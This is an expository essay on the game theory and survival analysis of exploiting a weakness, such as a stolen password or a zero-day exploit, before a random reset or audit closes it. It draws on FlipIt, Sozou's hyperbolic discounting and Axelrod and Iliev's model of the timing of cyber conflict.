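# How random resets and audits change the exploitation of a known weakness

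## The exploiter, the defender and the random ending

Exploitation under a random ending is a problem in decision and game theory. One player knows of a weakness in another's position and profits from it, and the other can end this at a time the first cannot predict. Suppose, for example, that a thief has copied an employee's password at a large firm, and the firm will sooner or later make the employee choose a new one. The thief does not know when. He could quietly read the account's mail until the password stops working, copy everything of value tonight, or leave the account alone until it holds something better. His best choice today depends on how soon the change is likely to come and whether his actions will make it come sooner.

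The thief decides when to start, how hard to exploit the account and whether to quit before someone stops him. The firm chooses a schedule of password changes, knowing that each change inconveniences its staff. The thief's decisions and the firm's schedule together determine how long the exploitation lasts.

### The players and what they know

The exploiter is the player who knows of the weakness and can profit from it. The defender is the player who can detect the exploitation or cut it off. The weakness may be a password, an unpatched fault in a program, a gap in a company's bookkeeping or a habit that an opponent at cards has noticed. The simplest assumption is that the exploiter gains a constant amount each day while using the weakness, but the daily gain may also depend on how hard the exploiter works it or on what is at stake that day. The gains stop at the ending, which may be a forced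 reset, an audit or the closure of the account. The window is the time from the exploiter's entry to the next ending. Once it closes, the exploiter has either lost the weakness for good or must work to regain it, for example by stealing the new password.

The two players usually know different things. *FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, introduced a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a cryptographic key, and the defender does not immediately notice when the attacker takes it. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to password resets, key replacement and cloud service audits. In a later extension, *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), the attacker can see the defender's moves. Noticing that a key has expired takes the attacker negligible effort compared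 with stealing the new one. The attacker therefore learns that its control has ended almost as soon as it happens, while the defender may never learn that the attacker had control.

A firm may reset a password without any sign of theft because it cannot see the thief. If it could, it would lock him out. In *Changing Passwords* (2010), Schneier says that the primary reason for putting an expiry date on any credential is to limit how long someone else can use a lost, stolen or forged one. For example, someone who steals a membership card that expires after a year can use it for at most a year. The card thief can read the expiry date and plan to the day, but the password thief cannot see when the reset will come.

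### The wait for the ending

Statisticians describe a wait of unknown length by its hazard rate. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the ending has not come by time t. The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the ending comes at t, given that it has not come before. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, writes it as the density f(t) of endings at time t, divided by the probability of lasting that long:

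λ(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Suppose a firm changes every password exactly 90 days after the last change, and a thief doesn't know how old his stolen password is. On the day he gets in, the time left is equally likely to be anything up to 90 days, so the hazard rate is 1/90 per day. If he is still inside after 60 days, at most 30 remain, and the hazard rate has risen to 1/30 per day. After 89 days, he knows that the change will come within a day. The hazard rate rises, even though the firm's rule stays the same, because he learns more about the date the longer he remains inside.

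One can also go the other way and recover the chance of survival from the hazard rate, by adding up the risks run so far:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx)

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, this becomes S(t) = e^(−λt), the exponential distribution, and the mean waiting time is 1/λ. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook, notes that no other distribution has a constant hazard rate and gives the median wait as about 0.693/λ.

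Suppose the firm resets passwords at random, on average once every 90 days. The hazard rate is 1/90 per day, so the thief has about a 1.1 per cent chance of losing access on any given day. His chance of still having access is about 72 per cent after 30 days, about 37 per cent after 90 days and about 14 per cent after 180 days. Half of all access windows close within 62 days, well below the 90-day mean, because a minority of very long windows raise the average.

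Resets that occur at a constant hazard rate form a Poisson process, and each reset is a Poisson arrival. *Poisson Processes*, a course-text chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, defines the process as one in which the intervals between arrivals are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The rate λ is also the average number of arrivals per unit of time. The firm in the example resets each password about four times a year on average, but a given password has a little under a 2 per cent chance of going a whole year without a reset.

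The property of Poisson arrivals that matters most for the exploiter is memorylessness. If T is the waiting time, then

Pr(T > t + x | T > t) = Pr(T > x)

The time already waited does not affect how much longer the wait is likely to be. A thief who has had access for 90 days has a 72 per cent chance of keeping it for another 30, the same as on the first day. The MIT text illustrates this with buses. If a bus comes regularly every 16 minutes, someone who has waited 15 minutes knows that it will arrive within a minute, but if the bus is memoryless, the expected wait is the same as at the start. If the buses often break down, a long wait suggests that the rest of the wait will be long too. Similarly, months without a reset may mean that the firm has dropped its policy, which the thief would welcome.

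When the thief gets in between two resets also makes no difference, because the wait for the next Poisson reset has the same exponential distribution however long ago the last one was. Even if the last reset was 80 days ago, his expected window is the full 90 days, compared with ten under the fixed rule.

A constant hazard rate is an idealisation, and Rodríguez thinks the exponential distribution is probably too simple to be useful in applications by itself. According to the NIST handbook, one can approximate any changing rate with a series of constant rates, such as one for each week or month. The ending may also never come. If there is some chance that the firm will never make its staff change their passwords, S(t) levels off above zero. The hazard rate and the survival function still make sense then, but there is no finite mean waiting time.

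### Blind resets, audits and detection through use

So far, nothing the exploiter does has affected the ending. This is true of a blind reset, such as a scheduled password change, which comes whether or not anyone is exploiting the weakness. From here on, λ stands for the hazard rate of blind resets alone. The exploiter can neither provoke nor prevent a blind reset, so it may lose any gain it puts off, which is a reason to take gains early.

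An audit is a check that ends the interaction only if it finds exploitation. For example, the firm's security staff might check the log-in records of randomly chosen accounts and lock any that they see an intruder using. An active exploiter faces this ending at a hazard rate α, but one that pauses does not face it as long as the staff look only at current activity and not at old traces. Audits can therefore make it worthwhile to pause or give up, which a blind reset at a constant rate does not.

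Detection through use is the extra hazard d that exploiting creates, even if the defender never checks. For example, the owner of an account may notice that money is missing. The exploiter has reason to take little at a time if the size of each theft raises the alarm, but to take everything at once if the number of thefts does.

If these endings occur independently, their hazard rates add, so an idle exploiter faces a total rate of λ and an active one faces λ + α + d.

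Schneier's advice on passwords depends on the relative size of λ and d, though he does not use these terms. He writes that the traditional case for expiry dates assumes a passive attacker who eavesdrops unnoticed, but someone who steals a bank password transfers the money out, and the owner notices. With d so high, a reset some weeks away hardly matters to either side. Schneier sees little sense in changing such a password regularly, though he thinks it vital to change it immediately after the fraud. By contrast, a relative or tabloid reporter who has the password to somebody's social-media account simply reads along. The owner may not find out for months, so d is close to zero and a blind reset may be the only thing that ends the snooping.

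His remaining case is harder to fit in. A spy in a company's network is likely to be quiet, like the relative, but he is unlikely to keep relying on the stolen password. He will install a back door or create his own account. A password change will then no longer shut him out, so the hazard rate he faces is lower than the firm's schedule suggests. A reset counts as an ending only if it shuts the exploiter out, and how often forced password changes do so is an empirical question.

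Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, separate the risks in a similar way, but count in periods rather than in continuous time. Their exploiter holds a means of breaking into a target's computers and must decide when to use it. They define persistence as the probability that it will still work in the next period if the exploiter leaves it unused, and stealth as the same probability if the exploiter uses it. With constant hazard rates and a period of one year, the translation is:

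- persistence = e^(−λ)
- stealth = e^(−(λ + α + d))

Here λ covers anything that closes the weakness whether or not it is used, including a routine patch. Dividing stealth by persistence leaves e^(−(α + d)), which reflects only the risk from using the weakness. In one worked example, Axelrod and Iliev assume that use halves the chance of survival, so α + d is about 0.69 per year whatever the value of λ.

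They also cite figures that give a rough sense of stealth and persistence. Attacks using zero-day exploits, which rely on previously unknown software faults, lasted 312 days on average. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that implies a stealth of about 31 per cent over a year. Of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent within three years, which implies a persistence of 98 or 99 per cent a year if rediscovery is the only danger. The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide, because they describe different sets of faults and an unused fault can disappear in other ways. Both probabilities also depend on the target. A firm lowers stealth by watching its network closely and lowers persistence by installing patches promptly.

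### The discount rate

The risk of an ending is one reason to prefer a gain today to the same gain next year. Another is impatience, which economists measure by the discount rate r, the rate at which a gain loses value to a player as it is delayed. In continuous time, a gain that arrives after a delay t is worth e^(−rt) of its face value. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, 100 dollars due in a year are worth about 90.50 today. Axelrod and Iliev instead use "discount rate" for the factor by which they multiply next year's gains. Their rate of 0.9 corresponds to an r of about 10.5 per cent.

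The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this way of weighing the future in 1937. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), he combined many motives that earlier writers had discussed separately into a single number, and he himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the formula requires. Frederick and colleagues want to separate the motives again. They use "time preference" for preferring to have something sooner rather than later, and "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later gain, including doubt about whether it will come.

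In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae observed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save more than those in dangerous ones. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote. Rae's sailors may have been no more impatient than other people, only less sure of living to spend their savings. Similarly, a thief may empty an account on the first night because of a high discount rate, r, or a high hazard rate, λ. According to Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, someone who cares only about the average gain should discount a reward exponentially if the risk of losing it has a known, constant hazard rate. A blind reset of this kind therefore raises the exploiter's effective discount rate from r to r + λ, exactly as an equal increase in impatience would.

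## Why a constant risk of ending works like a higher discount rate

The sum r + λ comes from multiplying a discount by a probability. Suppose the thief expects a document worth 1,000 dollars to reach the account in 30 days. Its average value to him today is that sum multiplied by the discount for the delay and by the chance that he still has access when the document arrives. For a gain at time t, the two factors combine to

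e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(r + λ)t)

With r at 10 per cent a year, impatience alone would reduce the value of the 1,000 dollars to about 992. If the firm also resets passwords at random, once every 90 days on average, the value falls to about 711. λ is then about 4.06 per year and r is 0.10, so nearly 98 per cent of the thief's effective discount rate comes from the resets, and his own patience makes little difference.

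Now suppose that the password earns him a steady v dollars a day for as long as it works. Each day's gain shrinks by the same factor, and the whole flow is worth

∫₀^∞ v e^(−(r + λ)t) dt = v / (r + λ)

We can check this by averaging over the possible window lengths. A flow that lasts exactly T days is worth v(1 − e^(−rT))/r, and a window of that length has probability density λe^(−λT). Multiplying the two and integrating over T gives v/(r + λ) again. If r is zero, the value is v/λ, the daily gain times the mean window, which is 900 dollars at 10 dollars a day and a mean of 90 days. A discount rate of 10 per cent a year lowers this only to 878 dollars. Without resets, the same flow at the same discount rate would be worth 36,500 dollars.

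Models that count in periods use factors instead of rates. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due next period, and h the chance that the ending comes within a period. A gain n periods away is then worth [δ(1 − h)]ⁿ of its face value. A steady v per period, with the first payment certain, is worth v / (1 − δ(1 − h)). With δ = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the combined factor is 0.72, and 100 dollars per period are worth about 357 dollars, compared with 1,000 dollars without the risk of ending. Setting δ = e^(−r) and 1 − h = e^(−λ) gives the continuous version. Adding h itself to the discount rate is accurate only for short periods. Over 30 days, the hazard in the running example adds up to 0.33, but the chance of a reset is 0.28.

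The same idea appears in several fields. Economists credit it to Yaari (1965), who included an unknown date of death in the problem of how much to consume and save, in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. According to Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, it has been well understood since then that the risk of death and time preference enter a person's utility symmetrically. Halevy also uses "death" to mean a broken promise or a reward that disappears, which is closer to the thief's situation. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. Crows, which eat the berries ripe or unripe, may come first and eat them all. If the crows arrive at a constant hazard rate, the blackbird should discount the ripe fruit at that rate. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial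 and error to collect rewards, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) interpret the usual discount factor as the probability that the task continues for another step, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*.

### When waiting pays

The effective discount rate tells an exploiter how long to wait for a prize that he can take only once and that grows in the meantime. Let G(t) be the size of the prize at time t, and suppose he gets nothing if the reset comes first. A plan to take it at time t is worth G(t)e^(−(r + λ)t) today. Differentiating with respect to t shows that this value is still rising as long as

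G′(t) / G(t) > r + λ

Waiting one more day adds G′ to the prize G, but the thief loses rG through impatience and λG through the chance that the reset happens that day. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the prize grows, in percentage terms, faster than r + λ.

If the prize grows by 1 per cent a day and resets come every 90 days on average, the reset rate λ is 1.11 per cent a day and the exploiter should take the prize now. If resets come every 120 days on average, λ is 0.83 per cent a day and he should wait. In this second case he should wait forever if the growth never slows, but the growth of any real prize eventually does.

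The same reasoning applies to a choice between prizes available at different times. Suppose the thief can take either 1,000 dollars tonight or 1,300 dollars in 30 days, but not both, and r is negligible. Waiting is worthwhile only if the later prize is at least e^(30λ) times the earlier one. With a mean reset time of 90 days, that factor is 1.40, so he takes the 1,000 dollars. With a mean of 180 days, it is 1.18, so he waits. If stakes can fall as well as rise, the exploiter needs a different rule, because he must judge whether today's stakes are unusually good.

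The simplest case with a definite best moment, with r again zero, is a prize that starts at zero and grows by a fixed g dollars a day. After t days the prize is gt and its growth rate is 1/t. That rate falls to λ at t = 1/λ, which is the mean reset time, so the thief should strike then. If the firm cuts the mean reset time from 90 days to 45, his best wait falls by the same amount.

The intruder's chance of reaching the best moment to steal before a reset is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent, whatever the value of λ. If the prize grows by 10 dollars a day, a mean reset time of 90 days gives him a 37 per cent chance of 900 dollars, worth 331 dollars on average. A mean of 45 days gives him the same chance of 450 dollars, worth about 166. Resetting twice as often therefore halves the firm's loss from each theft, but the firm would miss this benefit if it counted only the share of break-ins that ended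 in a theft.

A thief who finds money already in the account should take it sooner. If the prize starts at G₀, its growth rate is g/(G₀ + gt), which equals λ when the prize reaches g/λ. In the example, he should take the prize when it reaches 900 dollars, whatever the starting amount. If he finds 600 dollars, he waits 30 days and has a 72 per cent chance of collecting. If the firm halves its mean reset time, his threshold falls to 450 dollars and he takes the 600 dollars at once.

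The thief also loses little by striking on the wrong date. Starting from zero, with a mean reset time of 90 days, he averages 331 dollars if he strikes on day 90, the best date under the waiting rule, compared with 308 on day 60 and 316 on day 120. Real exploiters therefore have only a weak incentive to find the best date precisely.

### Choices that the hazard rate leaves unchanged

A higher λ does not necessarily make the exploiter more aggressive. Suppose the thief can either sell what he reads in the mail for 10 dollars a day or sell lists of contacts for 12, and both activities carry the same hazard rate. The activities are then worth 10/(r + λ) and 12/(r + λ), and he prefers the lists whether the firm resets its passwords every week or every ten years, because the hazard reduces both values in the same proportion.

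The hazard matters again when an option requires work now for a gain later. Suppose the thief can do 300 dollars' worth of work to set up a tool that raises his gain from 10 to 15 dollars a day until the next reset makes it useless. The extra 5 dollars a day are worth about 5/λ. With a mean reset time of 90 days, that is 450 dollars, so he does the work. With a mean of 45 days, it is 225 dollars, so he doesn't. Frequent resets make him less thorough here, whereas they made him hurry when the prize was growing. Similarly, breaking in is worthwhile only if the value of the flow, v/(r + λ), exceeds the cost of getting in, so a higher hazard rate can keep some thieves out without changing what the rest do once inside.

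The cancellation fails if the two activities carry different risks. If selling the lists is more likely to alert somebody, the thief has to weigh the extra 2 dollars a day against a shorter window. The part of the hazard that is the same under every course of action can still go into the discount rate. Replacing r with r + λ accounts for blind resets, so only the hazards that depend on the thief's conduct need separate treatment.

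### A hazard rate that the exploiter does not know

With a known, constant λ, the thief learns nothing about the risk by surviving. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that someone who prefers one dated reward to another under a constant hazard rate will still prefer it if the choice comes up again later. But if a thief knows that resets come at random and doesn't know how often, he learns something about their frequency from each week without one.

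Sozou analysed this case too. His decision maker believes that the hazard rate is constant but is unsure of its value. Suppose the thief's initial belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazard rates are then the most likely, but he does not rule out high ones. His overall chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−λt) over this belief:

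S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is a hyperbola, and it falls much more slowly than an exponential. If k is 1/90 per day, the average hazard rate is the same as before, but the thief now has a 50 per cent chance of lasting 90 days and a 20 per cent chance of lasting 360. If he knew the rate to be 1/90, the chances would be 37 per cent and 2 per cent. In *Hyperbolic discounting*, Said (2018) plots 30 exponential survival curves with hazard rates drawn from Sozou's distribution, and their average is hyperbolic. The curves with high hazard rates soon drop close to zero, and from then on the average depends almost entirely on the curves with low rates.

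The thief reasons in the same way from his own survival. Lasting t days is more likely if λ is low, so by Bayes' rule he multiplies his initial density by e^(−λt). The result is again an exponential distribution, with mean

k / (1 + kt)

In the example, the hazard rate he expects after t days without a reset is 1/(90 + t) per day. It halves from 1/90 to 1/180 after 90 days and falls to 1/360 after 270 days. This happens even if the firm has changed nothing, because he becomes more confident that it rarely resets.

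Suppose he again has the choice between 1,000 dollars now and 1,300 in 30 days. On the first day, the later prize must be at least 120/90, or 1.33, times as large for him to wait, so he takes the 1,000 dollars. If he gets the same offer after 90 days inside, the later prize need only be 210/180, or 1.17, times as large, so he waits. He has become more patient, but he has not gone back on a plan, because on the first day he would already have said that he would wait if the offer came on day 90. Halevy therefore describes the choices in Sozou's model as time-consistent.

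If r is zero and the prize grows steadily from nothing, its growth rate of 1/t always exceeds the expected hazard rate of 1/(90 + t). Waiting another day therefore always raises the expected prize, and there is no best moment to strike. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the best moment comes after about 530 days, compared with 88 days if the hazard rate were known to be 1/90. Only about one thief in seven would last 530 days.

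Steady flows cause a similar difficulty. Schultheis and colleagues prove that such a flow has infinite value if the belief about the hazard rate is exponential and there is no other discounting. In the example, half of all windows still end within 90 days, but the thief gives so much weight to hazard rates near zero that the expected length of a window is infinite. If he also discounts at 10 per cent a year, 10 dollars a day are worth about 2,900 dollars to him, more than three times the 878 dollars they would be worth if he knew the hazard rate was equal to the mean of his belief.

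This result depends partly on the exponential belief. Schultheis and colleagues use the gamma distribution, a more flexible family that includes the exponential as a special case. A gamma distribution can keep the average hazard rate at 1/90 while giving less weight to rates near zero. With a shape parameter of 2, for example, the mean window is 180 days, which is finite but still twice as long as with a known rate. Any uncertainty about a constant λ lengthens the mean window, because a rate below the average adds more days than a rate equally far above it takes away.

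People in experiments discount as if the hazard rate were uncertain. Said describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding in the early 1980s that many people preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Both answers are consistent with a hyperbolic survival function but not with a constant effective discount rate.

Dasgupta and Maskin doubt that Sozou's model explains changes of mind. In an example they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin, people choose in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April instead of an eight-hour one on 15 April, and then put it off when 1 April comes near. Sozou's model predicts that they would become even more willing to do it on 1 April, because a chore that has not gone away by late March probably never will. Dasgupta and Maskin instead explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a payoff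 will come. Halevy, however, notes that all the experiments he knew of on this question compared short delays with long ones at a single point in time, without asking the same people again later. The experiments therefore fit Sozou's formula but do not show whether a human exploiter would grow more patient with each month he survived.

### What the formula assumes

The formula v/(r + λ) requires a constant hazard rate that the exploiter knows. If the rate changes over time, Halevy's analysis gives an effective discount rate of r + λ(t) at each moment, so no single rate applies throughout. Suppose the thief thinks the firm is equally likely to force a password change every 90 days or to have no such rule, and he doesn't know how old the password is. His hazard rate on day t is 1/(180 − t). It rises from 1/180 to 1/90 over the first 90 days and then drops to zero, since a firm with the rule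 would have acted by then. The prize's growth rate may cross this hazard rate more than once, in which case he would have to compare striking before the danger peaks with waiting until it has passed.

A constant risk of ending works like a higher discount rate only if the exploiter's conduct also does not change the hazard rate. In *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing and commercial thinning*, Reed and Apaloo studied the removal of some trees to help the rest grow, which is believed to raise the risk of fire for a time. They show that if thinning does not affect the fire hazard, the forester can ignore fires and raise the discount rate instead. If it does affect the hazard, the forester must count the extra risk as a cost of thinning. Similarly, a thief whose activity might attract attention must count the extra risk of being stopped as a cost of that activity.

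So far the thief has also gained and lost nothing at the ending itself. Suppose instead that the ending brings him a sum L, which is positive if he can sell copied files afterwards and negative if he must pay a fine. The flow is then worth

(v + λL) / (r + λ)

If the window lasts 90 days on average, a 450-dollar fine when the window ends has the same effect as cutting the exploiter's gain by 5 dollars a day. Price (2011), in *When and to what extent do risk premia work?*, examines adding a premium to the discount rate to account for physical risks to forests. He treats salvage value after a loss and threats that depend on the age of the trees as separate cases.

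The formula fails most badly if the thief can get back in. Suppose he can steal each new password immediately at a re-entry cost of c, and that it is worth his while to do so. A reset then costs him c and leaves him where he was. If V is the value of having access, it must satisfy V = (v + λ(V − c))/(r + λ), which simplifies to

V = (v − λc) / r

The hazard rate is no longer in the denominator, so resets don't shorten his horizon and are just a running expense. If a new password costs him 100 dollars, resets every 90 days cost about 1.11 dollars a day on average, and his access is worth about 32,400 dollars, compared with 878 dollars when he had no way back in.

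Finally, multiplying a gain by the chance of collecting it assumes that the thief is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average amount. A risk-averse thief would prefer a smaller prize with a better chance of getting it. One can still discount at r + λ, but the discount must apply to his satisfaction from the money instead of the money itself. Suppose his satisfaction grows with the square root of the sum, r is zero and the prize starts at zero and grows by the same amount each day. He then does best to strike at time 1/(2λ), half the earlier figure. With a mean reset time of 90 days, he strikes after 45 days and has a 61 per cent chance that no reset comes first.

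Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend Sozou's model to people who are not risk-neutral. They find that someone with ordinary exponential time preferences can look like a hyperbolic discounter when payoffs are not credible, and typically more so if he tolerates risk well. This makes it hard to infer an exploiter's beliefs from his timing. A thief who strikes on day 45 may be risk-neutral and expect a reset every 45 days on average, or risk-averse and expect one every 90.

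## When to use a weakness that may soon be closed

A thief can plan when to use a stolen password if the value of the account grows steadily, but the value of a company's mail may rise one month and fall the next. He can see what the account holds today but can only guess what it will hold later. If using the password might also expose him, he has to decide whether today's contents are worth the risk of losing access to something more valuable later.

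In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied this decision for governments. A double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon can surprise an enemy, but using it may reveal it. The government can use it now or save it for an event that may matter more. During the Second World War the British were reading German coded messages, and one writer claimed that they ignored a warning of the air raid on Coventry to protect the secret. Axelrod notes that other historians dispute the story.

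He illustrated the choice with a die game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. A player who acts on any roll earns 7 dollars on average, and one who holds out for a three or better earns 8.25, the highest possible average. Holding out for a six loses 3 dollars on average.

### The value of holding a weakness

Axelrod and Iliev adapted this model to attacks on computers. Each year the exploiter learns the current stakes s, his gain from using the weakness now. He knows how likely each level of stakes is in later years, but not when it will occur. Let S be the stealth of the weakness, P its persistence and w the value today of a dollar gained next year.

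He picks a threshold T and uses the weakness whenever the stakes are at least that high. If G(T) is his average gain in the years when he acts, the value V of holding the weakness is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

If he acts, he collects the gain and has a chance S of still holding the weakness next year. If he waits, he collects nothing but has the better chance P. V appears on both sides because a weakness that survives the year is worth as much as it was at the start. Solving for V gives

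V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

In the paper's main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, from 1 to 6. The discount factor w is 0.9, and using the weakness halves its chance of survival from P to S = P/2. If the weakness never disappears while unused (P = 1), the exploiter does best by acting only on a roll of 4 or higher. He then acts in half of all years and gains 5 on average when he does, so the value of the weakness, V, is 2.5/(0.1 + 0.225), or 7.69. V is 7.50 with a threshold of 3 and 7.33 with a threshold of 5. It drops to 6.36 if he acts on every roll and to 5.71 if he waits for a 6.

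Comparing the two choices at given stakes leads to the same answer. Acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so he should act if

s ≥ w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is what he expects to lose by using the weakness, which is the chance of survival he gives up multiplied by what the weakness would be worth next year. In the example this is 0.45 × 7.69, or 3.46, so using the weakness is worthwhile on a roll of 4 but not on a roll of 3.

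### How blind resets lower the threshold

A blind reset with probability h per year multiplies both P and S by 1 − h. P and S appear in the formula for V only as wP and wS, so the reset has the same effect as lowering w to w(1 − h). This lower factor is the yearly form of the effective discount rate described earlier.

Axelrod and Iliev calculate V for persistence from 0.1 to 1.0, always with stealth at half of persistence. They do not discuss resets, but a reset reduces persistence and stealth in the same proportion, so their figures for a persistence of 0.9 also describe a weakness with P = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of a reset each year. This interpretation and the last two columns below are extensions of their paper, based on the same assumptions.

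| Chance of a reset per year | Best threshold | Value V | Chance that he acts in the first year | Average total gain, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7.69 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.52 | 67% | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 5.27 | 83% | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 4.27 | 100% | 4.4 |

Resets make the exploiter less choosy. Without them he ignores half of all rolls, but with a 60 per cent chance of a reset each year he acts on every roll. His total gain falls by more than half, while his average gain in the first year rises from 2.5 to 3.5. A defender who loses what the exploiter gains therefore loses less in total but more in the first year.

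The incentive to adjust is weak when resets are rare. An exploiter who kept his threshold at 4 with a 10 per cent chance of a reset would get 6.37 instead of 6.52, a loss of about 2 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance, he would get 3.42 instead of 4.27, a loss of 20 per cent. This effect should therefore appear in real behaviour only where resets are frequent compared with changes in the stakes.

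That comparison matters more than the number of resets in a year. Axelrod, crediting William Harris, notes that a constant yearly risk means a higher risk per event in peacetime, when important events are rare, than in wartime. Suppose the firm resets passwords at random every 90 days on average, the thief discounts future gains at 10 per cent a year, and each use of the password still halves its chance of survival. If the stakes change every week, the chance of a reset between one roll and the next is about 7.5 per cent, and he waits for a 4 or higher. If they change every 90 days, the chance is 63 per cent, and he acts on any roll. Similarly, a government that expects a long peace has reason to use a secret for lesser aims, such as influencing what a rival invests in defence.

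### Why stealth and persistence have opposite effects

An exploiter wants a weakness with both high persistence and high stealth, but higher persistence is a reason to wait, while higher stealth is a reason to use the weakness sooner. With persistence fixed at 0.8, Axelrod and Iliev show that the best threshold is 3 if stealth is 0.4 or less, 2 if it is 0.5 or 0.6, and 1 if it is 0.7 or 0.8. As stealth increases from 0.1 to 0.8, the value of the weakness rises from 4.29 to 12.50.

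The loss from using the weakness, w(P − S)V, explains the difference. Persistence and stealth both make the weakness more valuable. Higher persistence increases the loss, but higher stealth reduces it because it shrinks the gap between P and S faster than it raises V. When stealth equals persistence, the exploiter loses nothing by using the weakness and should do so every year, however low the stakes.

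Two defences can therefore reduce the value of a weakness by almost the same amount but have different effects on when the exploiter uses it. With a persistence of 0.8 and a stealth of 0.4, the weakness is worth 5.77 and the best threshold is 3. Closer monitoring that cuts stealth to 0.1 reduces the value to 4.29 and leaves the threshold at 3, so the exploiter still lets a third of his opportunities pass. A blind reset with a 50 per cent chance each year reduces the value to 4.27 but lowers the threshold to 1, so he takes every opportunity until he loses the weakness.

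Resets reduce the exploiter's patience less when a rare event could be worth a great deal. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs the most important events are far more important than typical ones, and they suggest modelling the stakes with a die whose faces are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Under their formula, with P = 1 and no resets, the exploiter should wait for stakes of 16, the fifth face of the die instead of the fourth. A 10 per cent chance of a reset does not change this. At 30 per cent he should accept an 8, and even at 60 per cent he should still pass up the two smallest stakes.

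If the stakes never change, the exploiter gains nothing by waiting. Acting now is worth the full value V, whereas waiting a year and then acting is worth only wPV, which is always less. The paper's example is a criminal with stolen credit card details, who should use them as soon and for as long as he can. Since he already has reason to start at once, a higher chance of a reset can't make him start any sooner.

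Axelrod's 1979 paper suggests that countries withdrawing troops or disarming in stages can make the stages about equally important, so that neither side has an incentive to wait for a particular stage and then break the treaty. This works only if each side gains more by keeping the treaty than by breaking it at any stage. Otherwise, a side that intends to cheat does best to cheat immediately.

Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to the trade in zero-day exploits, some of which reportedly sell for more than $100,000. In a busier market, more people earn money by searching for flaws, so someone else is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target. Like a blind reset, rediscovery could make an exploit useless before its holder uses it. Axelrod and Iliev therefore expect holders to use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes, and prices to fall.

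A quiet period is weak evidence that a defender is safe, because a patient exploiter does nothing while the stakes are low. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

### Cases that the model explains afterwards

Axelrod and Iliev discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made some of them speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual. It went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev rate its stealth as good and its persistence as probably low, because it relied on four separate zero-day exploits. They also judge that the stakes were very high, since a delay was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All of this favours immediate use, which they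 think is what happened.

Their rating of persistence is open to doubt. Their browser figures imply that a flaw has a yearly persistence of 98 or 99 per cent. If that held for each of four independent flaws, there would be a 92 to 96 per cent chance that all four escaped rediscovery for a year. Stuxnet attacked different software, and routine updates might have closed one of its flaws, but using four flaws does not by itself make persistence low.

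Axelrod and Iliev's second case is the attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested haste. Such poor stealth would normally favor waiting for a better occasion. They explain the early attack by high stakes, because Iran presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They do not measure those stakes separately.

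One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases does not fit their model. In 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat, China halted exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these materials. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, so China could not use the same threat again. The threat had high persistence and low stealth, so under the model it was better to save it for a graver dispute, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early.

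These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody estimated stakes, stealth and persistence before the attacks, so high stakes, high stealth or low persistence can each be used afterward to explain an early strike. High stealth and low persistence are the explanation given for why China spies on American companies routinely instead of waiting for a crisis. If none of the three explains an early strike, as with the rare earths, one can still call it a mistake. To test the model, someone would have to estimate all three before looking at when the exploiter acted.

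### An alternative with losses and changing gains

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the model "an excellent start" but think that nobody can measure its stakes. They argue that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political climate. They also object that the model draws each year's stakes independently, although crises usually grow out of earlier ones. Finally, the model does not explicitly include losses that come after discovery, such as the diplomatic harm from the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

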